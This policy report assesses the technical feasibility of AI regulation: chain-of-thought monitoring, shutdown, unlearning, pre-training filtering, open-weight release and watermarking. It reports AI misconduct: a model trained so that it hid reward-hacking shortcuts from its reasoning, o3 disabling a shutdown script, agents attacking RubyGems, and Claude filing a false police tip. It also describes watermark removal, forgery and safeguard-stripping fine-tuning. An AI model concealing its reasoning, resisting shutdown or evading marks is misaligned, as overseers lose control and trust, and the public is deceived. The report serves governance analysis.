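A simpler obstacle is that the person responsible for oversight may not be allowed to read the model's reasoning. Under Article 14, this person usually works for the company that uses the system, not the one that trained the model. According to product documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google shows the full text in one of its consoles but not through its programming interface. Anthropic lets customers choose to see the reasoning, a summary or neither. Lawmakers could require developers to show authorised overseers the full text without waiting for new research.

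### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can also damage the chain of thought by training on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that, over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had mostly stopped cheating.

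If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed about four times as many. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any released model, but the o3-mini researchers had seen the same effect when they trained heavily against a chain-of-thought monitor.

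A regulator could easily make this problem worse. If the law punished companies whenever a model's reasoning contained signs of deception, the easiest way to comply would be to train the model not to write them down. A better rule would forbid developers from directly rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, which Google says it already avoids. But Google penalised it by accident, so a ban on doing so deliberately would not have prevented it. Someone would have to check what the grading program could see during training, which an embedded evaluator with access to the training code could do. Developers could also report how often their models take a known shortcut without mentioning it, measured on tasks where a program can detect the shortcut from the solution.

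These checks need regular updating. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it was unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, because the test for this did not exist yet.

### Noticing in time

Several incidents in 2026 became known only long after they happened. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, write that OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May and that independent researchers discovered this only recently. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

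Records of how an AI system was used may be deleted before anyone notices a problem. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers can have it keep none. Google's cloud service keeps such logs for 90 days in its standard tier. Lawmakers could require companies to keep logs longer, but the logs contain people's private conversations, and Ansari compares monitoring at this level of detail to communications surveillance.

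Faster detection is partly an ordinary engineering problem. After the August incident in one of its own hacking tests, AISI paused its riskiest tests, began monitoring each run live, and tightened its controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A specialist government body added live monitoring only after an incident, which suggests that many ordinary companies don't have it either. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that AI companies responded to the summer's incidents by locking down their systems, but that their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the models can do.

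### Reviewers who approve too readily

Someone has to respond to the monitor's alarms. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a week, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which nine will be real. At two minutes each, checking them takes more than 330 hours. If the company cuts the rate of false alarms to 0.01%, its staff can check every alarm in under four hours, but a monitor that flags fewer actions will usually miss more of the harmful ones.

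A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms is likely to dismiss the next one. People also tend to defer to a machine even when they have plenty of time and know the subject well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

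Article 14 names this tendency, *automation bias*, and requires developers to provide high-risk systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware of it, though awareness may not be enough to overcome it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers find the same misleading match convincing.

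Companies can save human review for the actions that matter most. An agent could read files freely but wait for approval before it deletes records or sends money. Companies can also test their reviewers by slipping known bad actions into the queue and counting how many get through, as airport security services do with fake weapons. A regulator could ask for that figure, which would be better evidence of human oversight than a document stating that a trained person was present.

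### Twenty mechanisms, and whom they stop

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI while it is running, such as usage records, output filters, limits on what agents may do, and off-switches. The review relies mainly on academic papers and product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. For 15 of the mechanisms, at least one of these companies already sells or operates the underlying technology. Ansari calls these 15 deployable, meaning that a regulator could build on an existing product, though the product may not yet do what the regulator needs.

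A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two, where the second rater was more cautious. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be reliable.

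Ansari then rated each mechanism against developers, companies that run models, users, and people who fine-tune models, at three levels of skill and resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against the least capable users, six against moderately capable ones, and three against the most capable. Displaying the chain of thought was adequate only against users of low or medium capability, because a company that runs a model can hide the model's reasoning, and someone who fine-tunes the model can train it to reason less legibly.

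No mechanism was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state uses its own computers, so it bypasses a company's filters, account checks and billing system. Ansari gave partial credit to signed records of tool calls, proof that a model ran inside a protected area of a chip, and limits on how many requests a customer can make. The credit for request limits seems generous, because those limits affect only what the state still buys from a commercial platform.

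### Stopping hosted and downloaded models

A *hosted* model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. The host can slow a customer's access, suspend the account or withdraw the model from everyone. Ansari finds that the large providers have procedures for at least some of these steps. A legal duty to shut down a hosted model on a regulator's order is therefore feasible now.

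The model must not be able to interfere with its off-switch. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that it had told OpenAI's o3 to allow a script to shut down its computer, and that o3 disabled the script in 7 of 100 runs. A host can cut off a model's access to its servers whether or not the model complies.

Even a reliable off-switch would not solve every problem. Article 14 requires a system to stop in a "safe state", but an agent stopped after moving half of a hospital's records to a new database would not be in a safe state. Companies can prepare for this by having agents work in reversible steps. But if an agent has already broken into someone else's computers and started programs there, switching off the model does not stop those programs. A regulator might also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on, so companies that use AI for essential work need a tested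 way of continuing that work without it.

Once a model has been downloaded, a shutdown order reaches only the people the authorities can find. The authorities can tell websites to remove the weights and order known businesses to stop using them. Most large companies would probably comply, but private copies would keep working. Ansari notes that a model running on a personal computer has no shared system for monitoring it. Developers can't solve this by building an off-switch into the software, because anyone with the weights can run them with different software. Retraining can also remove any tendency to shut down on command. The remaining option is a control built into the chip, which has its own difficulties.

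A shutdown duty is therefore much more useful if it applies before a developer publishes the weights, because afterwards it mostly affects people who were already willing to comply.

### Verdicts on the four requirements

These ratings apply Ansari's maturity scale to the evidence above. "A company that cheats" means one that runs the model and wants to deceive its regulator.

| Requirement | Cooperative company | Company that cheats | State that runs the model itself |
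|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what the system does | Deployable | Near-term, with records that outsiders can verify | Needs research |
| Understanding why | Needs research, though written reasoning already gives useful clues | Needs research | Needs research |
| Noticing trouble in time | Near-term | Needs research | Needs research |
| Stopping a hosted model | Deployable | Deployable if a cloud company that obeys the order controls the computers | Speculative |
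| Stopping a downloaded model | Deployable for copies the company controls | Speculative without controls in the chip | Speculative without controls in the chip |

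## Can knowledge be removed from a trained model for good?

Governments can't enforce a shutdown order on most copies of a downloaded model. Lawmakers who worry about open-weight models would therefore like developers to publish only weights that don't contain dangerous knowledge. A release rule might require that a model can't help someone make a virus more contagious, and that users can't easily restore this ability afterwards.

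Privacy and copyright law create a similar demand. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, and someone whose medical history was in the training data may want it removed from the model too. Both policies depend on developers being able to permanently remove something from a model or keep it out.

### Why a fact has no single place in the weights

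One training document affects many of a model's weights, and each of those weights also helps the model with unrelated subjects. This makes deleting a fact from a model harder than deleting a customer's address from a database, where the address is stored in one row. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single piece of information in a model's weights.

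Models can also infer information that no single training document contained. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A developer could leave all high-school chemistry out of the training data, but the model would then be useless for much harmless work.

Knowledge has been *removed* from a model when the data behind it no longer influence the weights. *Suppression* means that extra training or a filter stops the model from producing certain outputs, although the weights may still contain the knowledge. Most machine unlearning methods for generative AI only suppress knowledge. Developers usually test these methods by asking the model questions, but a model that still contains the knowledge may give the same answers as one that has lost it. Suppression may be enough for a hosted model, but not for an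 open-weight one, because users can undo it.

### Retraining without the data

The most thorough method is to delete the unwanted data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers call this the "gold standard" because data the model never trained on can't have affected its weights.

Retraining is expensive. The model with 70 billion weights from the earlier example would take about 4.4 million chip-hours to retrain, or roughly $9 million at $2 an hour. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, or 90 with an extension. A company that collected its requests and retrained every 45 days would spend about $70 million a year on this one model, and the largest models cost many times more. Some methods reduce the cost by dividing the training data among separate components, so that a deletion affects only one. But the developer has to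 build the model this way from the start, and Bogen and colleagues consider such methods too expensive for most generative AI.

The company also has to find the data. A person may appear in the background of a stranger's holiday photograph, and someone has to decide whether that photograph counts as that person's data.

Even after perfect deletion, a model may still produce the unwanted material. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, a language model could guess a person's state of health by combining details in a prompt with what it learned about similar people.

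### Unlearning after training

Unlearning methods start from the finished model and use a tiny fraction of the compute that retraining would take. The developer collects a "forget" set of texts on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set of texts on everything else. A short round of extra training then makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady. One of the stronger methods, *circuit breaking*, scrambles the internal activity that the forget texts trigger.

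Removed knowledge tends to come back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the argument that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" around abilities that the model still has. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper. Researchers call such changes *tampering* when they undo a model's safeguards, even by accident.

Researchers often measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that defences do much worse in outsiders' tests than in their developers' own. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.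 Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, tuning each attack to the model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The main comparison covered models of up to 8 billion weights.

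These results are about refusals, which are a form of suppression. A model that never learned the dangerous material has nothing to suppress, so it might hold up better.

### Filtering before training

The best evidence for this idea comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who trained several models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

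1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist. More than 90% of the documents passed and needed no further check.
2. A small language model read the flagged documents and judged whether they were really about the unwanted subject, so that ordinary biology could stay in.

The second stage used less than 1% of the training compute. In a stricter version, the team skipped this stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

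Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested them on harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. In the harder format, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the removed material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times the limit for the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo the effect of filtering. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes and could break a safeguard this way without noticing.

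The 10,000-step attacks needed little compute. Each took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be a greater obstacle. The texts and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to get. The difficulty of getting data would stop many amateurs but do little to stop a state with its own biologists, and once someone shares a suitable data set, the cost falls for everyone else.

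Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did as well as unfiltered models in other subjects, including biology. They were also ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

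The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the models in both studies were tiny by current standards. By the 6 × N × D estimate, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold. A much larger model might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, or infer the missing facts from permitted ones. Casper and colleagues also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

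Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It seems to work for specialised scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training data, but it does not reliably prevent tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking is a particularly hard case, because defenders need much the same knowledge of software flaws as attackers, and a model without it would be worse at programming.

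### When the model can look things up

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if someone puts the fact in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the abstract with the question, the models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied text, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

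Many models now search the web by themselves, so this is a serious gap. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model's help. But a beginner who finds the paper may not understand it, and Bogen and colleagues note that a model could explain the difficult steps of a recipe the user already has. Human experts are also better than beginners at searching for technical information, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much worse a filtered model with a search tool would do on realistic tasks. A regulator would need the result of such a test before treating filtering as protection against a determined user.

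For hosted models, the gap can be useful. A company could filter its model and then give vetted biologists access to a separate library of sensitive papers, which the model would read only when working for them.

### What deletion law asks for

In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for many large technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, including when a model counts as anonymous (EDPB, 2024). The answer matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

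The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Authorities should decide case by case, considering how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model, according to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that if a company trained its model unlawfully, authorities can fine it, temporarily restrict its processing, or order it to retrain the model or erase part or all of the data set. But if the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful training does not necessarily make its later use unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

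European authorities don't treat every model as a copy of its training data, so they have to judge whether someone is likely to be able to extract personal data from a given model. This judgement has the same weakness as a capability test, because a tester's failure to extract someone's address doesn't prove that nobody else could. It is harder to make for an open-weight model, because attackers have full access to the weights for as long as they like.

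Whether suppression is enough depends on the law's purpose. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Google could hide certain search results from users in Europe without deleting the underlying information. A similar duty for chatbots would be feasible, though imperfect, and a filter that blocks facts about a person would have to store enough information to recognise that person. Hiding the output doesn't address a complaint that the company never had permission to use the data.

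Copyright is even harder to handle, because US courts ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" to a protected one, which no formula can settle. A filter that blocks everything resembling Spider-Man would also block lawful parodies. Bogen and colleagues advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, instead of expecting perfect results.

Objections are much easier to handle before training, when the company only has to leave a file out. In 2025 Meta let European users object before it began training on their public posts. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews five years of supervising AI and covers the right to object, the legal basis for using data, and the duty to use no more data than necessary. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* of 4 December 2026, the regulator said it had been in contact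 with global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

None of this reaches the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Should developers publish the weights?

Many businesses already use open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of their figures. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 of its daily exchanges with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely these models are used.

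The House chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, Smalley (2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. Models can be harder to trace than equipment. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes.

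The companies had good reasons to choose open-weight models, which they can run on their own servers, adapt to their work and use without depending on one supplier's prices. The release of DeepSeek's R1 also let independent scientists study the safety of a model close to the frontier, and much of the research on tamper resistance would be impossible without public weights. Supporters argue that open release keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

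The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo the release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users found that it flattered them and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss in this way, and the larger version of that model has more than 3 million downloads a month. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

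The danger also grows as open-weight models improve. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier. The report puts the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

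A strict American release rule would not bind Zhipu. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission writes in *Two Loops* (2026) that China has gone "all in" on open-source AI, and businesses that could no longer get new American models would have more reason to use Chinese ones. The House chairs want the US to develop competitive open-weight models. This would reduce dependence on China, but users could strip the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one.

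Withholding a model's weights achieves little if people can already download something equally capable, and much more if the model would give attackers a new ability. Release conditions should therefore be strictest for models well ahead of the open-weight models already available. The AI Act makes a similar but rougher distinction, exempting open-weight models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

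Regulators could also require better evidence before a release. Casper and colleagues found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could achieve. A law could require such tests. It could also require *staged release*, in which the developer first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later. Staged release works with existing technology, but it can't reveal every use people will find once they can change the weights.

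### Maturity of the methods and policies

These ratings apply Ansari's maturity scale to the evidence above.

| Method or policy | Adversary | Maturity level |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without given documents | None; the company cooperates | Deployable if the company can find the documents, but expensive |
| Unlearning after training | Ordinary users of a hosted model | Near-term, as a way to suppress answers |
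| Unlearning after training | Users who fine-tune the weights | Needs research |
| Filtering before training | Ordinary users without the missing information | Near-term for specialised scientific knowledge |
| Filtering before training | Users who fine-tune the model or give it the missing information | Needs research |
| Release rule: staged release | None; the developer cooperates | Deployable |
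| Release rule: tampering tests before publication | None; the developer cooperates | Near-term, because no standard test exists yet |
| Release rule: hazardous knowledge must stay out | Skilled users | Needs research |
| Release rule: hazardous knowledge must stay out | A state | Speculative |
| Deletion right: leave a person's data out of future models | None; the company cooperates | Deployable for data the company can identify |
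| Deletion right: erase data from an existing model without full retraining | None; the company cooperates | Needs research |
| Deletion right: erase data from copies already downloaded | Anyone who keeps an old copy | Speculative |

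## Can AI-generated content be marked so that the mark lasts?

Marking rules require a model's output to carry a signal that software can recognise, so that a newspaper could check a leaked recording for the signal, for example, or a social network could label a synthetic video before it spread.

### The law since August 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small companies.

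The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a company can comply without solving any open problem. However, whether the rule helps people recognise AI-made content depends on how well the marks last.

California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes it as very similar to the EU rule, but the Act covers only images, video and audio. It requires large providers to include hidden marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as this is feasible. Since September 2025 China has required visible labels on AI-made content that might mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Chinese platforms must check uploads for these labels.

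### What the Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts completed on 10 June, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50. By 18 November, according to the Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the image company Midjourney are not on the list, although the law also binds them if they offer their systems in the EU.

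According to the Code, no single marking technique is good enough for most content, so images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, or no mark if it is shorter than 200 tokens.

The marks should survive ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and filming a screen with a camera. Companies must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal and copying. The Code sets no maximum error rate, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its marks against its own benchmarks. Two companies could both report that their marks are robust but mean different things, and a regulator would have no common test for comparing them.

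### Metadata, watermarks and logs

*Provenance metadata* is signed information, attached to a file, about the file's origin and edits. The main standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed. The software computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and uses a private key to sign it together with a statement such as "made with AI". Anyone can check the signature with a public key, and forging one without the private key is practically impossible.

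Signed metadata is easy to remove because it is stored beside the picture in the file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, Fritz (2026) notes that many platforms also strip metadata to save space or protect privacy. The standard doesn't require anyone to verify the signed statement, so false information can carry a valid signature.

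In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, and it did so in the description, where few people would look. The EU rule did not yet apply, but Article 50(2) binds the companies that generate content, not the platforms that display it. The Code only encourages platforms to keep the metadata.

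A *watermark* is a statistical signal hidden in the content itself, such as tiny changes spread across thousands of pixels in an image. It survives a screenshot much better than metadata does, but it usually holds less information, and a detector can only estimate how likely the watermark is to be present.

Companies can also keep a record of what their systems produce. *Fingerprinting* stores a compact description of each image or recording and compares later files with it, while *logging* stores the text itself. Both still work after someone has removed every mark from the content. However, a log of everything a chatbot has written would contain many people's private letters and medical questions. Under the Code, both methods are optional and neither can replace marking.

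### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the tokens in one half somewhat more likely. The split changes at every step so that the text doesn't keep repeating the same words.

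A detector with the key repeats the splits and counts how many of the favoured words the text contains. By chance, about half of the words in any human text will be favoured. The detector measures the excess with a *z-score*:

z = (F − T/2) / √(T/4)

where F is the number of favoured words and T is the total number of words. (Strictly, the detector counts tokens.) In a text of 200 words, chance alone gives about 100 favoured words, with a typical deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 150, z is 50/7.1, or about 7.1. A human text would score that high less than once in a trillion times.

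Suppose someone rewrites the text and only 110 of the 200 words are still favoured. The z-score falls to 1.4, and roughly one human text in 12 would score as high. But if the same 55% of words were favoured in a text of 2,300 words, z would be 4.8, which is strong evidence of a watermark. Rewriting therefore hides the watermark much better in a short social media post than in a long report.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), another study for the Commission, gives an example with actual model output. A watermarked passage about turtles had 72 favoured tokens out of 100, for a z-score of 4.4. A passage from the same model without the watermark had 51 out of 91, for a z-score of 1.15.

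### False alarms

A detector reports a watermark when a text's score reaches a chosen threshold. Research papers commonly use a threshold that produces false alarms on 1% of human texts, which is about 117 favoured words in the 200-word example. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million human texts. If it also checked 10,000 watermarked texts and caught them all, about half of the flagged texts would be human-written.

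Puccetti notes that a busy provider might want fewer than one false alarm in a million. The threshold then rises to about 134 favoured words out of 200. For a 40-word passage, the threshold would be about 35, which few watermarked passages of that length would reach.

Checking text with several companies' detectors also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a teacher checks an essay with 20 detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly reports a watermark is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Companies that share a checking service will need much stricter thresholds than those in most research papers.

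### SynthID and Claude

Google showed in 2024 that a company could watermark text on a large scale. Its method, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a kind of knockout tournament. In one version that Puccetti describes, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities. A first secret list cuts these to four, a second list to two, and a third picks the winner. Google applied the watermark to some of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and, across nearly 20 million responses, found no significant difference between users' ratings of responses with and without it. The comparison mainly tested whether watermarking would make the answers worse, and its result doesn't show that the mark resists removal.

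*How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses a version of the same method. The watermark changes only the source of the randomness, so Claude still chooses among words it might have used anyway. It contains nothing that identifies the user. It is weaker in factual passages and computer code, where the model often has only one right choice. For instance, the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica".

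Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that apply its watermark, which by December 2026 included older models as well as new ones. Six of the older models may not apply it reliably if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe. Images and other supported files get C2PA metadata instead.

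A detected watermark means that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, but a detector can't tell whether Claude's changes went beyond that. Translations by Claude also carry the watermark, so a university that treated it as proof of cheating could punish a student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it.

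### Tests of removal and forgery

Researchers have been most successful at removing marks from images. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner tested a general attack on seven image watermarks. After the attack, detectors recognised even the most resistant watermark in at most 43% of the images. In a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little effect on image quality.

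Audio watermarks have similar problems. In *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine of them against 22 types of attack in 109 configurations and found that none withstood every attack.

Whether a text watermark lasts depends heavily on the attacker. Abdulrahman Diaa and colleagues trained small models to rewrite watermarked text, and reported in 2025 that the models evaded detection more than 96% of the time. The training took less than seven hours on one chip. In August 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its watermark, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes it, according to CREATe. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but that replacing every word will.

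*Forgery* means putting a company's mark on content that its system didn't make. Andreas Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could forge some image watermarks after seeing just one marked image. A politician caught on camera could use such a forgery to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues forged and removed text watermarks with an average success rate above 80%, after spending less than $50 on queries to the watermarked model.

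Defending against both attacks at once is hard. A watermark that survives ordinary editing also survives malicious edits. In the 200-word example, someone could change a few words to turn safe medical advice into dangerous advice. Even with ten fewer favoured words, z would be 5.7, and the detector would still attribute the text to the company. A digital signature prevents this, because any change to the text invalidates it, but an attacker can delete the signature. Puccetti finds that combining the two doesn't fully solve the problem, since someone can delete the signature and then alter the watermarked text.

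### The impossibility argument

*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2023), argues that no watermark can resist every attacker who tries to remove it while keeping the content's quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still a good answer to the original request. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

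Under these assumptions, the attacker keeps changing the text and discards any change that lowers its quality. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the request, and almost unrelated to the model's original answer. Most good answers can't carry the watermark, or the detector would constantly raise false alarms on good text from other sources. The watermark is therefore probably gone. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or a model as strong as the one that wrote the text. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so the first assumption may become more realistic as models improve.

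Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested both assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). After hundreds of edits, every text still showed traces of the original. Automated quality checks were right only 77% of the time, so errors accumulated during the attack. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% counting only texts that human reviewers judged to be still good.

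These low figures apply to the random attack in the proof, and the models that Diaa's team trained did far better. The experiment therefore shows that the theoretical attack is inefficient, not that watermarks are safe. But the proof doesn't rule out marks that survive ordinary editing, or marks that cost more to remove than most people will pay. It also doesn't apply to digital signatures that prove where a real photograph came from, because a forger gains nothing by removing them.

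### Labelling what honest people make

Most people who use an image generator have no reason to hide it. A mark on their images only has to survive compression, cropping and reposting for platforms to label them automatically. Google has already watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID system.

Before the law applied, the main obstacle was that companies made little effort to mark their content. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only a minority. The law can fix this without new research, because a regulator can generate pictures with a company's product and check whether the company's detector recognizes them.

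If people get used to seeing labels on honest users' AI-made images, they may assume that an image without a label is real. That would make it easier to deceive them by removing the mark.

### Catching people who want to deceive

Someone who plans to fake a politician's voice can remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. Open-weight generators make the second option easy. The original Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from 2022, applied its watermark in a separate step that users could leave out. Developers can instead train a watermark into the weights, but fine-tuning may erase it.

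Under the Code, a company that releases a model under an open-source licence only has to advise users, in its documentation, not to remove metadata marks. Regulators could require websites that host models to offer only versions with a built-in watermark, but people already have copies without one on their computers.

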